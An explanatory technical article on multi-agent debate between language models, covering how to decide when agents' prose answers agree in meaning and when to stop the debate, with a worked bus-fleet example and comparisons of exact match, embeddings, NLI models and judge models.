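# Detecting When Language Models Agree in Meaning, and When to Stop a Debate Between Them

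## Why a debate between models needs a test for agreement

Multi-agent debate gets one answer from several language models. Each model, or agent, answers the same question, reads the others' answers, and answers again. The agents may be copies of one model or different models, and a debate between different models is called a multi-model debate. People use debate because an agent that has made an arithmetic mistake or invented a date will often drop the error after comparing its answer with the others. But agents keep replying as long as they are prompted, so whoever runs the debate needs a way to tell when they have agreed on an answer.

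The procedure goes back to *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, by Yilun Du, Shuang Li and colleagues (May 2023). An older proposal with a similar name, by Irving, Christiano and Amodei in 2018, has people judge the agents' arguments, whereas in the 2023 procedure the agents try to reach a common answer without a human judge. In round 1, each agent answers alone. In each later round, a program copies the other agents' latest replies into each agent's prompt and asks for an updated answer. After the last round, the program takes the answer the agents share or, if they still differ, the majority answer. Some designs end with a formal vote instead, and others have a further model write a synthesis of all the replies.

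In the conference version of the paper, Du, Li and colleagues (2024) show two agents solving a puzzle about a treasure chest. It holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent gets the correct total, 595 gems, on its first attempt. The other sets up its equation wrongly and gets 225. After reading its partner's solution, it corrects the number of rubies but miscounts the emeralds and answers 560. The agents don't both answer 595 until round 3.

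If that debate had stopped after two rounds, the agents would have been split between 595 and 560, with no majority. Du and colleagues mostly used three agents and two rounds, to save computation. They note that debates are not guaranteed to converge, but their agents reached consensus on about 89% of arithmetic, grade-school maths and general-knowledge questions. Researchers still usually fix the number of rounds in advance. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) followed Du and colleagues in using three rounds of discussion before a vote, and *Stay Focused* (Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2025) ran every debate for seven rounds. Fixing the number means guessing how much discussion a question needs, and using the same guess for easy and hard questions.

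### Numbers, letters and prose

The obvious improvement is to stop when the agents agree. Agreement is easy to detect on a benchmark question because the prompt can specify the format of the answer. Du and colleagues told their agents to finish each maths solution with a single number inside a box (a typesetting command that a program can find). On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, the agents had to finish with a letter in brackets, and on one chess task with a letter and a digit naming a square. A program extracts the marked string from each reply and checks whether the strings are identical, so nobody has to read the reasoning, which can differ completely. This is exact-match agreement, and where it applies there is little reason to use a more sophisticated test.

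Comparing answers as strings stops working when the answers are prose. Du and colleagues asked for bullet-point biographies of computer scientists in one of their tasks, and for that task alone they left out the comparison with simple majority voting, because "there is no method to take a majority vote over responses". In their excerpt from a debate about David S. Johnson, after two rounds one agent's biography begins by calling him "a computer scientist and mathematician" and the other's "an American computer scientist and mathematician". The next two bullets hardly overlap. One agent lists his election to the National Academy of Engineering and his prizes, while the other lists his employers and research areas. Neither list contradicts the other, so whether the two agents agree about Johnson depends on what counts as agreement.

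A looser comparison, which counts texts as the same if they share most of their words, can mistake disagreement for agreement. For example, "The new grid connection will be ready by 2028" and "The new grid connection will not be ready by 2028" contradict each other but differ by only one word.

In an invented example, a city asks three agents whether it should replace all its diesel buses with battery buses by 2030. In round 1, agent A answers "Yes, provided the depot's grid connection is upgraded by 2028". Agent B answers "No. Convert the short routes, about 65% of the fleet, by 2030". Agent C answers "Convert roughly two thirds of the fleet by 2030, short routes first". The agents then read one another's answers. In round 2, A changes its answer to "Yes in principle; about two thirds by 2030 is realistic if the grid connection is upgraded", while B and C repeat theirs.

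Whether A, B and C now agree depends on which parts of their answers are compared. The opening words of A and B take opposite sides, and those of C take neither. The figures agree, since all three answers now give roughly the same number of buses. The conditions differ, because A's answer still calls for a grid upgrade that is missing from the other two. Exact match would count three different answers in both rounds, which is correct for the strings but doesn't help the city.

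Agreement, stability and correctness are easy to confuse. Agents agree when their claims, the statements they make however they word them, match in the same round. Their answers are stable when they no longer change from round to round, whether or not they match. B and C, for instance, were stable from round 1 to round 2, but that alone does not settle whether they agreed with each other. Neither agreement nor stability guarantees that an answer is correct. Du and colleagues tried debate between copies of a small chat-tuned Llama model and report 100% consensus on MMLU, but debate with that model scored 47.7% on the exam.

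Companies already offer to tell users where models agree. Microsoft has a mode called Model Council in Researcher, the research agent of its Copilot assistant, for customers in an early-access programme. A GPT model and a Claude model each write a full report on the same question, and a separate judge model summarises where the reports agree, where they diverge and what is unique to each. The divergences include differences "in magnitude, framing, or interpretation" (Microsoft, 2026). OpenRouter's *Fusion* also has a panel of models answer in parallel. A judge model then sorts the responses into consensus, contradictions, partial coverage, unique insights and blind spots, and writes the final answer from that analysis. These products do not run a debate over several rounds, but their judges still have to solve the bus problem. Their mistakes matter because Microsoft's help page tells users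 that the comparison lets them choose "with higher confidence".

### What a badly timed stop costs

The test for agreement also determines how long the agents debate. A false stop means ending a debate as settled when the agents still disagree. Suppose a detector reports a consensus because A, B and C all mention about two thirds of the fleet. If they disagree about the grid upgrade, the city will have ordered its buses with that dispute unresolved, and the report of consensus will have hidden what the city most needed to check.

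Agents tend to say very quickly that they agree, so asking them is a doubtful test of agreement. Becker and colleagues found that in 99% of cases their agents first reached agreement within two turns. Kaesberg and colleagues compared decision rules using three Llama 3 agents with different expert personas, changing only the rule. Under their consensus protocols, each agent states whether it agrees with the previous message, and the debate ends once enough agents do: more than half, more than two thirds, or all of them, depending on the protocol. Under their voting protocols, the agents discuss for three rounds and then vote, with a further round after a tie. Consensus took 1.42 rounds on average and voting took 3.38. Most of that gap exists because nobody could vote before the third round, but 1.42 rounds is still very short. One of the voting rules, approval voting, let agents endorse as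 many solutions as they liked. It failed to produce a decision in 59% of cases, largely because the agents approved every solution, which resulted in a tie.

Quick agreement can make a debate's final answer less accurate. With the smaller Llama 3 model, consensus beat voting by an average of 2.8 points across three knowledge exams but trailed it by 13.2 points across three reasoning tasks. The gap was wide on MuSR, a set of long murder mysteries, where voting scored 54.8% and consensus 28.4%, but the two were level on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer. The MuSR gap can't simply be attributed to stopping too soon, because the protocols differ in more than their length and the shorter debates did better on the exams. Du and colleagues provide cleaner evidence from a comparison of two prompts on grade-school maths. The prompt that pushed agents to defer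 to each other produced 96.1% consensus after three rounds, against 92.3% for the one that encouraged them to hold their ground, but the second prompt led to more accurate final answers. Kaesberg and colleagues also saw agents refine the first agent's draft instead of proposing their own, and report a gain of 3.3% on StrategyQA from having every agent write a draft before reading anyone else's.

Continuing a debate that has already settled is a missed stop, and its most visible effect is wasted computation. With $n$ agents, every extra round takes $n$ more model calls, and in each call the agent reads $n-1$ replies. In tests by Du and colleagues, three agents debating for two rounds wrote 548 tokens (word fragments) per arithmetic question, while a single agent wrote 96. For a biography, the three agents wrote 967 tokens and the single agent wrote 221.

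The less visible cost is that a settled debate can come unsettled. Becker and colleagues call this problem drift, and they measure it by scoring the group's answer after every round. If $M(\hat y^{(r)}, y)$ is the score, between 0 and 1, of the round-$r$ answer $\hat y^{(r)}$ against the reference answer $y$, then the change in round $r$ is

$$\text{FOCUS}_r = M(\hat y^{(r)}, y) - M(\hat y^{(r-1)}, y),$$

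and a debate has drifted if these changes add up to less than zero over a run of rounds. With Llama 3.1 agents, between 7% and about 15% of debates drifted at some point on the reasoning and knowledge tasks, and between 75% and 89% on summarising, paraphrasing and translating. The second range needs some care. Any fall in score counts as drift, however small, and for those tasks the score was BERTScore, which measures how close a text comes to a reference text, so harmless rewording can register as damage. On multiple-choice questions a fall means that the group dropped a right answer for a wrong one. Recovery was far from certain: 45% of drifting debates on ethics questions got back to their earlier level, but only 8.5% of those on translation.

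Becker and colleagues had eight experts examine 170 debates that had drifted to find out what went wrong. An expert could give one debate several labels, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| What the experts found | Debates | Share of 170 |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of progress (repetition, circular discussion) | 60 | 35% |
| Low-quality feedback (too much criticism, or too much agreement) | 45 | 26% |
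| Lack of clarity (overanalysis, insignificant changes) | 43 | 25% |
| Failure to follow the task | 35 | 21% |
| Gaps in knowledge, including invented facts | 28 | 16% |
| Logical errors | 28 | 16% |
| Low-quality engagement with other agents | 25 | 15% |
| Linguistic errors | 23 | 14% |
| Some other error | 8 | 5% |
| None of these | 29 | 17% |

These are shares of debates already known to have drifted, so they do not show how often debates fail in general. The experts also read only the messages from the drifting turn and the turn before it. Lack of progress, the most common finding, cannot lower a score by itself, as Becker and colleagues note, because the score changes only if the answer does. But they describe agents that have converged, have nothing new to add, and keep suggesting small changes that make the solution worse, so failing to stop the debate does harm. Over seven turns with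 voting, accuracy fell by an average of 4.65%.

Kaesberg and colleagues tested extra rounds separately by having three agents discuss StrategyQA questions for one to ten rounds before voting. Accuracy fell slightly as the rounds increased, then jumped at ten. They do not really explain the jump, so the results are weak evidence that extra rounds hurt and no evidence that they help. They also challenged the agents' final answers by asking whether they wanted to change them. This made little difference on the knowledge exams, and on the reasoning tasks it left about 3% of the challenged answers worse.

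Still, one short round isn't necessarily the safe choice. Depending on the task, 4% to 38% of the debates that Becker and colleagues ran ended with a better answer than they had after the first turn. Du and colleagues found that accuracy on arithmetic kept rising as they added rounds. All these results come from 2023 and 2024 models, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, and stronger models may well drift less. But even with those models, arithmetic and translation evidently needed debates of different lengths.

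An alternative to stopping a debate early is to let it run and catch drift as it happens. Becker and colleagues tested this with a judge model that compares the solutions from two consecutive turns and flags a decline. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the judge caught 57% of the cases of drift, but only 15% of its flags were correct. Regenerating the flagged turns reduced the average loss from 4.65% to 2.59%.

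## Deciding what counts as the same claim

We have to decide what a detector should detect before we can build it or count its errors. In the bus debate, that means deciding which differences between the three answers matter. Researchers usually start from entailment. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is, and two texts are semantically equivalent if each entails the other.

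Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, applied this definition to the answers of language models. They wanted to know whether a model that words its answer in many ways is really unsure, or is just repeating itself. They compare each answer together with its question, because "Paris" alone is not a statement and entails nothing. As a reply to "What is the capital of France?", it entails "The capital of France is Paris", and the entailment also holds in reverse. With $q$ for the question, $a$ and $b$ for the answers and $\models$ for "entails", the definition is

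$$a \equiv_q b \quad\text{if and only if}\quad (q,a) \models (q,b)\ \text{ and }\ (q,b) \models (q,a).$$

Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that theories of meaning are contested, but they think one can set many of the difficulties aside for a specific model and use. That is fair for quiz questions, but harder to accept as answers get longer.

### Harmless details

*Addressing Uncertainty in LLMs to Enhance Reliability in Generative AI* (Kaur, Samplawski and colleagues, 2024) compares "Paris" with a reply that names Paris and adds that it is a romantic city with more than 2,000 years of history. The long reply entails the short one, but the short one doesn't entail the long one, so the two fail the definition, even though nobody asking for the capital would see a disagreement. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (Grewal, Bonilla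 and Bui, 2024) gives similar examples. In one, both answers describe mammals as warm-blooded animals with hair, but one adds "like humans and dogs", and an NLI model (a classifier that labels pairs of texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral) did not find entailment in both directions. These examples are hand-picked, so they show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

Kaur and colleagues address this by accepting entailment in either direction. The long answer about Paris then counts as a match, but vague answers also match almost anything. "Convert 10% of the buses" and "Convert 90% of the buses" both entail "Convert some of the buses", so an agent could be counted as agreeing with everyone by giving a vague answer.

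A better remedy is to ask which information is relevant. *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (Bulian, Buck and colleagues, 2022) gives a rule for grading a model's answer against a reference answer. The model's answer can replace the reference if it leaves out no relevant information and adds nothing misleading or excessively superfluous, given the question and the passage that contains the answer. Under this rule, "secondary school" can replace "secondary school teachers" because the question was about which teachers are retiring. But "rain" can't replace "infrequent rain" in an answer about the weather in Southern California.

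The rule works in only one direction. For a question about which acquired condition causes immunodeficiency, raters accepted "HIV/AIDS, or the use of immunosuppressive medication" in place of "HIV/AIDS", but the reverse swap would lose relevant information. A debate has no reference answer, so a detector must require that neither answer leaves out relevant information that the other contains. Answers that differ only in harmless details then count as the same. The detector can also drop the ban on superfluous text, since an agent that pads its answer isn't disagreeing with anyone.

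But relevance also depends on what the answer will be used for. Suppose one agent adds "starting with the northern depot" to its plan for the buses. A finance officer who needs the number of buses can ignore the addition, but an engineer deciding where to put the chargers can't. Both may have asked the agents the same question, so the detector's builder has to know the answer's intended use as well as the question.

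### Hard cases

Some differences cause trouble again and again, and a builder should decide how to treat them in advance.

Negated claims can differ in how much they reject. "The city should not convert the whole fleet by 2030" and "The city should convert none of the fleet by 2030" both reject full conversion, but the first is compatible with converting 90% of the buses. Agent B's "No" is like the first, because it denies only that the city should replace *all* the buses. It can therefore be compatible with A's "Yes in principle; about two thirds", and a detector that compares opening words will report a conflict that may not exist.

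Some quantities that look different are identical once converted to the same unit, such as the sea level rises of "50–140 cm" and "0.5–1.4 m" that Bulian and colleagues give as an example. Others differ slightly, and comparing them requires a tolerance, meaning a difference small enough to ignore. In a fleet of 200 buses, 65% is 130 and two thirds is about 133, a gap that matters a good deal on an invoice but hardly at all in a ten-year plan.

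Words such as "some" and "most" set the scope of a claim. "Most routes suit battery buses" entails "Some routes suit battery buses", but not the reverse. In conversation, people often take "some" to mean "some but not most". Linguists call this an implicature, meaning something a listener infers from the choice of words that the sentence doesn't state. Readers who draw this inference will think the two sentences conflict, while others will think the "some" sentence is only weaker. Choi (2026), in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, reproduces a pair that divided 100 people in roughly this way. Given "Tourist Information offices can be very helpful", 25 judged that "Some Tourist Information offices are very unhelpful" follows, 26 that it contradicts the first sentence, and 49 that it does neither.

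Conditions also produce one-way entailment. "Convert two thirds by 2030" entails "Convert two thirds by 2030 if the grid connection is upgraded", but not the other way round. The city buys the same buses on either advice if the upgrade goes ahead, but only the unconditional advice still applies if it falls through.

Hedges are harder to compare. "The upgrade will be finished by 2028" and "The upgrade will probably be finished by 2028" may express different degrees of belief, or the same belief in different styles. If agents state their confidence as a percentage, it can have a tolerance like any other quantity. Otherwise, someone has to decide whether "probably" counts as a difference.

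Agents can also reach the same conclusion for different reasons, as in "Convert two thirds, because the long routes exceed the batteries' range" and "Convert two thirds, because the budget covers no more". A new grant would undermine the second recommendation but not the first. So the reasons matter if the city expects to reuse the answer when its circumstances change.

Comparing verdicts alone will miss differences in reasoning, even when the same person gives both verdicts. Riedler, Orth and colleagues (*In the Eye of the Beholder*, 2026) had the same five people judge whether a statement followed from a photo's caption and then whether it followed from the photo itself. They compared each person's two explanations for the 170 statements on which the pattern of disagreement had changed, which gave 850 pairs. In 157 pairs the person kept the verdict but changed the reason, compared with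 234 in which both stayed much the same.

### The same word in two senses

Two agents can agree on all the facts about a depot even when their wording is contradictory. One might write "The depot is ready for battery buses" and the other "The depot is not ready for battery buses". The first statement may mean that the chargers are in place, and the second that the grid connection can't yet supply them.

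Philosophers call a disagreement a verbal dispute when it arises only because people use a word or phrase differently. David Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes* (2011) begins with an example from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them, and some people argue about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "going round" means being north, east, south and west of the animal in turn, but not if it means being in front of it, then at its side, then behind it. The dispute ends once the people arguing separate the two meanings.

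People can't always say what they mean by a word, so Chalmers proposes a test that doesn't require definitions:

1. Bar the disputed word.
2. Look for a sentence without that word which the parties still disagree about, where the disagreement is more than verbal and is part of the original dispute.
3. If there is such a sentence, the dispute has substance. If there isn't, it is wholly verbal, with one exception described below.

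Roughly, one disagreement is "part of" another if settling the smaller one would lead reasonable people to settle the larger one. Chalmers compares two examples. If people who disagree about whether O.J. Simpson is a murderer can't use the word "murderer", they will probably still disagree about whether he slashed his ex-wife's neck with a knife. People who disagree about whether Pluto is a planet may find nothing left to dispute once they can't use the word "planet". In the depot example, a program could bar the word "ready" and ask both agents to restate their answers. If both then write that the chargers are installed and the grid connection is too weak, they agree.

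The test is just as useful on agreements. Chalmers notes that people can agree merely verbally, when they accept the same sentence because they understand it differently. A careless detector is more likely to miss these cases than merely verbal disagreements. Suppose B says "65% of the fleet" and means the 200 buses in daily service, while C says "two thirds of the fleet" and also counts 40 in reserve. The percentages nearly match, but when B and C restate their claims without the word "fleet", B's figure is 130 buses and C's is 160.

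The exception is a word so basic that the dispute can't be stated without it. Chalmers's example is a language whose only moral term is "good", though he thinks such cases are rare in English. He also warns that the test isn't mechanical, because whoever applies it must recognise whether the remaining disagreement is itself verbal. Sometimes the word itself matters. If the city has signed a contract that pays the builder once the depot is "ready", it can't dismiss a dispute over that word as merely verbal.

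### Why a tolerance does not sort answers into groups

Strict two-way entailment is transitive, meaning that if $a$ and $b$ entail each other, and $b$ and $c$ do too, then $a$ and $c$ must as well. Since every answer also matches itself and matching works in both directions, transitivity guarantees that the answers fall into separate groups, one for each meaning. Kuhn and colleagues rely on this to compare each new answer with only one member of each existing group.

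A tolerance destroys this property. Let two percentages match if they differ by at most 5 points:

$$x \sim y \quad\text{if and only if}\quad |x-y| \le 5.$$

Suppose three agents answer 60%, 65% and 70%, and a difference of 5 points counts as a match but a difference of 10 doesn't. Then 65% matches both of the other answers, but they don't match each other. The answers therefore can't be sorted into groups in which each answer matches every other answer in its group and none outside it.

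A smaller tolerance doesn't help. If matching were transitive with any tolerance $t$ above zero, then 0 would match $t$, $t$ would match $2t$, and so on, until 0 matched 100 and every percentage counted as the same answer. So if agents can give any percentage, a tolerance produces clean groups only if it is zero or so wide that everything matches.

Rounding produces clean groups, but it puts the boundaries in arbitrary places. With rounding to the nearest 5%, 63 and 67 both become 65 and count as the same, but 67 and 68 count as different, although they are closer together. The same problem affects any standard of "close enough in meaning", because a chain of small rewordings can turn one claim into a quite different one. A program that groups answers by closeness may therefore produce different groups depending on which answer it starts with.

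### How far people disagree about entailment

The argument so far has assumed that people can at least recognise entailment. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) ran the best-known test of that assumption in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*. They took 100 sentence pairs from each of five existing datasets and showed every pair to 50 crowdworkers. Each person assumed that the first sentence was true and rated how likely the second was on a slider from definitely false to definitely true. After removing unreliable raters and unusable pairs, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

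They then tested whether the disagreement was noise around a single right answer. If it was, the ratings for a pair should form one bell curve. For each pair, they set aside 10 ratings, fitted the rest with one curve and also with a mixture of several, and compared how well each predicted the held-out ratings. A single curve was enough for most pairs, but in 20% of pairs a second curve had more than a fifth of the weight. For example, raters split over whether swatting something is necessarily forceful.

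Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found that people disagreed more when they saw more of the context. In a separate set of pairs, the variance of the ratings was 0.34 when raters saw single words, 0.41 with sentences and 0.56 with a full paragraph. They call the result exploratory, since a paragraph is harder to read and tired raters produce noise. But Riedler and colleagues also found no clear drop in disagreement when they replaced captions with photos. Disagreement fell for 63 of their 225 statements and rose for 85.

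The people who disagreed in that study were still fairly confident in their answers, so they were not simply guessing. Among annotators who had read the captions, average confidence on a six-point scale was 5.39 when all five chose the same label and 4.67 when they split three to two. The statements had all been labelled neutral in an earlier dataset, so the results are weak evidence of how often people split on ordinary sentences.

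A builder also cannot find the contested pairs by searching for words like "not", "most" and "only". Choi analysed 3,113 pairs, each with 100 labels, and found that negation, quantifiers and related features explained only a few percent of the variation in disagreement. These pairs came from a collection of items on which only three of five original annotators had agreed, so the result might differ for ordinary text.

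### Does disagreement mean there is no right answer?

There is often a fact about whether two answers agree, so a detector can be right or wrong about it. Most of Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's pairs had a consensus. Some disagreement is also error, which researchers can partly separate out. *EVADE* (2025) describes how the dataset VariErr NLI includes a second round of judgments on whether each annotator's explanation supports the label they chose.

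The more important objection is that the raters were answering a loose question. Researchers on inference often use an informal definition, under which one text entails another if a typical reader would infer that the second is "most likely true". Pavlick and Kwiatkowski likewise kept their instructions light on purpose and told raters to use their best judgment. If one rater takes "some" to mean "not most" and another doesn't, both have followed the instructions. Their disagreement shows that the instructions allow two standards, each of which may still have right answers.

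*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) tested how much a written standard helps annotators agree. Three groups of 20 people, each with different instructions, labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
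|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Detailed guidelines removed most of the disagreement, while a short definition didn't reduce it. Identifying hate speech is a different task from comparing claims, so the size of the effect may not carry over. Still, the result suggests that telling a human or machine judge that answers agree when they "mean the same thing" may not be enough to produce consistent judgments.

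Bulian and colleagues collected ratings that are closer to the task. They first asked simply whether the second answer could be used in place of the first, but raters were often confused about the details. They replaced this with a longer question that explicitly mentioned missing, misleading and superfluous information, and avoided the word "equivalence" because people interpret it differently. With the final wording, two ratings of the same example agreed 92% of the time, and Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance, was 0.84. The study had no comparison group, and the answers were short phrases from Wikipedia passages. Raters would probably disagree more about recommendations on bus fleets.

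A written rule removes part of the disagreement and provides a definite standard for checking a detector's answers. But agreement doesn't show that the rule is good, because twenty people who follow the same bad guideline will agree with one another. Röttger and colleagues also point out that no guideline covers every case, so some personal judgment always remains.

### A written rule for the bus debate

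For the bus debate, the rule must specify at least which question the answers must settle, how far apart two numbers can be and still match, whether conditions count, and whether reasons count. Two city officials might make these choices differently. A finance officer drafting a budget needs to know roughly how many buses to plan for, while a procurement officer about to sign a contract needs to know what the city can safely commit to.

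| | Budget rule | Contract rule |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What share of the fleet should the city convert by 2030? | What share should the city commit to converting by 2030, and on what conditions? |
| Tolerance | Every pair of answers within 5 points | Every pair of answers within 5 points |
| Conditions | Ignored | Must match; an answer that states none counts as unconditional |
| Reasons | Ignored | Ignored |
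| Verdict on round 2 | A, B and C agree | B and C agree; A does not |

The budget rule and the contract rule are both reasonable, but they give opposite verdicts on round 2, where A and C both give roughly two thirds and B gives about 65%. Under the budget rule, the opening "Yes" and "No" don't count and the figures are at most 1.7 points apart, so the debate is over. (In round 1 it wasn't, because A was still recommending the whole fleet.) Under the contract rule, the debate should continue, because A's advice depends on a grid upgrade and the advice of B and C doesn't.

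The contract rule treats silence about a condition as "no condition", but B and C never mention the grid and may simply assume that the upgrade will happen. The rule therefore risks a missed stop, which here adds one more round in which the program can ask them. Ignoring conditions risks a false stop, after which the city may own 130 buses that it can't charge. For a contract, the extra round is clearly the less serious mistake. The budget rule also has a gap, since A calls two thirds "realistic" while B and C recommend it. The verdict above assumes that a forecast counts as a recommendation, but the finance officer should write down whether it does.

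It also helps to record which part of the rule decided each verdict. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that annotators usually don't record which guideline they relied on, so nobody can later trace a label to its guideline. If the log of the bus debate contains "A differs from B: condition on grid upgrade", an official who thinks the upgrade is certain can overrule that one point without repeating the whole comparison. The record can still mislead, because an annotator can choose the label first and then find a guideline to fit it, and a judge model might do the same. The officials may similarly be tempted to choose a rule that gives the result they want. After round 2, for example, anyone who wants the debate to end could choose the budget rule. The officials should therefore fix the rule before they read any answers.

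## Comparing two short claims

Once the city's officials have written their rule, a program has to apply it to pairs of answers. It can compare the words, compare embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the texts), run an NLI model in both directions, or ask a judge model whether the answers agree. Each method takes more computation than the one before, from almost none for comparing words to a full model call per comparison for the judge.

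Researchers have published accuracy figures for all of these methods. Many are high, but most of the figures come from short factual answers or from matching an answer to a reference that someone had already checked. The agents in the bus debate write recommendations with conditions attached, and nobody has a correct answer to compare them with.

### Words

The test that needs the least computation is exact match after normalisation. A program lowercases both texts, strips the punctuation and articles, and checks whether the results are identical. This removes trivial differences but often fails to match different names for the same thing. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a study of models that predict events, gives the example of a question whose answer is "Federal Bureau of Investigation". Stripping full stops makes "F.B.I." match "FBI", but the program needs a list of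 abbreviations to match either to the full name.

A looser test counts shared words. If $|a|$ and $|b|$ are the numbers of words in two answers, and $|a \cap b|$ is the number they have in common, the F1 score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,|a \cap b|}{|a| + |b|},$$

which runs from 0 for no shared words to 1 for the same words in any order. A relative called ROUGE-L counts only words that appear in the same order in both texts.

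Kuhn and colleagues graded model answers against reference answers using both exact match and ROUGE-L. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, exact match accepted 39.4% of the answers, while ROUGE-L with a low threshold of 0.3 accepted 50.6%. On CoQA, where the questions form a conversation about a passage, the figures were 64.6% and 82.4%. When they graded 200 answers by hand, the ROUGE-L grades were right 96% of the time on TriviaQA and 89% on CoQA, so exact match must have rejected many correct answers.

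That result doesn't make word overlap a good test of agreement. Overlap works well enough when the reference answer is short, such as a surname, because it only has to detect whether the reply contains that answer. With other answers, it can give a low score to two that agree and a high score to two that contradict each other. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) points out that "The early Polish state" and "Poland" have an F1 of 0, although they meant the same thing as answers to the question. The two sentences saying that the new grid connection will and will not be ready by 2028 have an F1 of 0.94.

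String comparison is enough when the answer has a fixed form. If the answers are numbers, a program that extracts them can also apply a tolerance more reliably than any other method. For prose, exact match is still worth running first because it takes almost no compute, and claims that match usually do agree in meaning. Word overlap shouldn't be used to decide whether prose claims agree.

### Embeddings

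An embedding model turns each answer into a vector, and the program compares the directions of the two vectors. For embeddings $\mathbf{e}_a$ and $\mathbf{e}_b$, the cosine similarity is

$$\cos(\mathbf{e}_a,\mathbf{e}_b) = \frac{\mathbf{e}_a \cdot \mathbf{e}_b}{\|\mathbf{e}_a\|\,\|\mathbf{e}_b\|},$$

and the answers count as the same if it reaches a chosen threshold, say 0.9. The method is cheap because the model reads each answer only once, however many answers there are to compare it with.

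Grewal and colleagues argue for cosine similarity using three pairs of answers that say roughly the same thing but fail the test of two-way entailment. Despite the small differences between the answers, their cosine similarities are high, at 0.974, 0.927 and 0.893. In one pair, one answer says that mitochondria "produce energy for the cells" and the other says that they provide "energy to cells in the body".

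Embedding similarity can also be high when two claims differ in ways that matter. Grewal and colleagues compared embeddings and entailment as ways to measure how consistent a model's repeated answers are, and so predict whether an answer is correct. With a Llama 3.1 model on NQ Open, a set of real user questions with short answers, the embedding method classified 78% of the correct answers as correct, compared with 65% for the entailment method. But it also classified 26% of the incorrect answers as correct, compared with 17% for entailment. Grewal and colleagues consider this trade-off worthwhile, and it may be for predicting correctness. It is less attractive in a debate, where a false match can end the discussion.

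Embeddings mostly capture what a text is about, and two texts that contradict each other are nearly always about the same thing. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares a long sentence from a grant announcement, which says that additional funding "may be available", with a harmless rewording that says it "may very well be available". Their cosine similarity is 0.96. Negating one of them raises the similarity to 0.98, so no threshold can accept the first pair and reject the second. This is a single example with one embedding model, chosen to make the point, but other papers describe the same problem. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) cites earlier findings that pairs such as "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" get high similarity, and that embeddings are also insensitive to antonyms. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) calls the problem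 "negation blindness" and tests newer, general-purpose embedding models for it by comparing "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase and with its negation.

Embedding models may handle numbers even worse. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) tested 13 of them on retrieving texts that differ in their numerical details. Their average accuracy was 0.54, compared with 0.50 for guessing. They scored highest, 0.62, on decimals such as 0.5, and did no better than chance on four-digit whole numbers. They also treated "8%" and "0.08" differently. The proposed explanation is that training focuses on the overall similarity of sentences and paragraphs, so a detail such as one number gets little weight.

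*Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) found something similar by comparing embeddings of numbers directly. Similarity tracked numerical closeness better than it tracked shared characters and word fragments in only five of the models. In the others, 199 could easily be closer to 191 than to 200. Those models are unsuitable for a city that needs to distinguish 65% of a fleet from 15%.

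To address some of these faults, *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* retrains embedding models to separate a claim from its negation or from a more hedged version, using sets of three sentences written by a language model. A builder could use such a model, but would have to check it separately on numbers and conditions. Ordinary embeddings are best used to find which claims are worth comparing, for instance by matching sentences about the depot in two answers. Another method should then decide whether those sentences agree.

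### Entailment in both directions

An NLI model is a better fit for the job, since one of its three labels is "contradiction". In the procedure that Kuhn and colleagues introduced, the program

1. joins the question to each of the two answers,
2. gives both texts to the NLI model, with a separator between them, and records its label,
3. swaps the texts and runs the model again,
4. counts the answers as equivalent only if both labels are "entailment".

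Their classifier was a version of DeBERTa, a language model small enough to compare a pair in less time than the main model took to generate one token. To check it, they labelled 300 samples from each dataset by hand. The classifier was right on 92.7% of the TriviaQA samples and about 95% of the CoQA samples (their paper gives 95.5% in one place and 95.3% in another).

These accuracies are good, but they are overall figures, so they don't separate false matches, which lead to false stops, from missed matches, which lead to missed stops. They also depend on the answers being well formed. Kuhn and colleagues repeated the check on 100 comparisons after raising the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to 1.5. Many of the answers were nonsensical combinations of words from the passage, and accuracy fell to 61%. Agents in a debate seldom write nonsense, but the drop shows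 that accuracy measured on one kind of text may not hold for another.

*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on the same answers. GPT-4-turbo generated the questions from a prompt that gave "Name a continent on Earth" as an example, and a person narrowed them to 131 with more than one correct answer. GPT-4o-mini answered each question 100 times, and one person sorted the answers by meaning. The NLI model, a newer DeBERTa, compared the answers without their questions. GPT-4o-mini was also one of the methods compared, prompted to judge whether one answer entails the other. The embedding method grouped answers within a fixed cosine distance of each other.

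The table gives the results for questions whose answers had several meanings. Pairwise agreement is the share of pairs on which the method and the person agreed. Normalised mutual information compares the two sets of groups as a whole and is 1 if they are identical.

| Method | Pairwise agreement | Normalised mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| NLI model, both directions | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o-mini, both directions | 0.84 | 0.72 |
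| Embeddings, distance up to 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Embeddings, distance up to 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| Embeddings, distance up to 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.27 |

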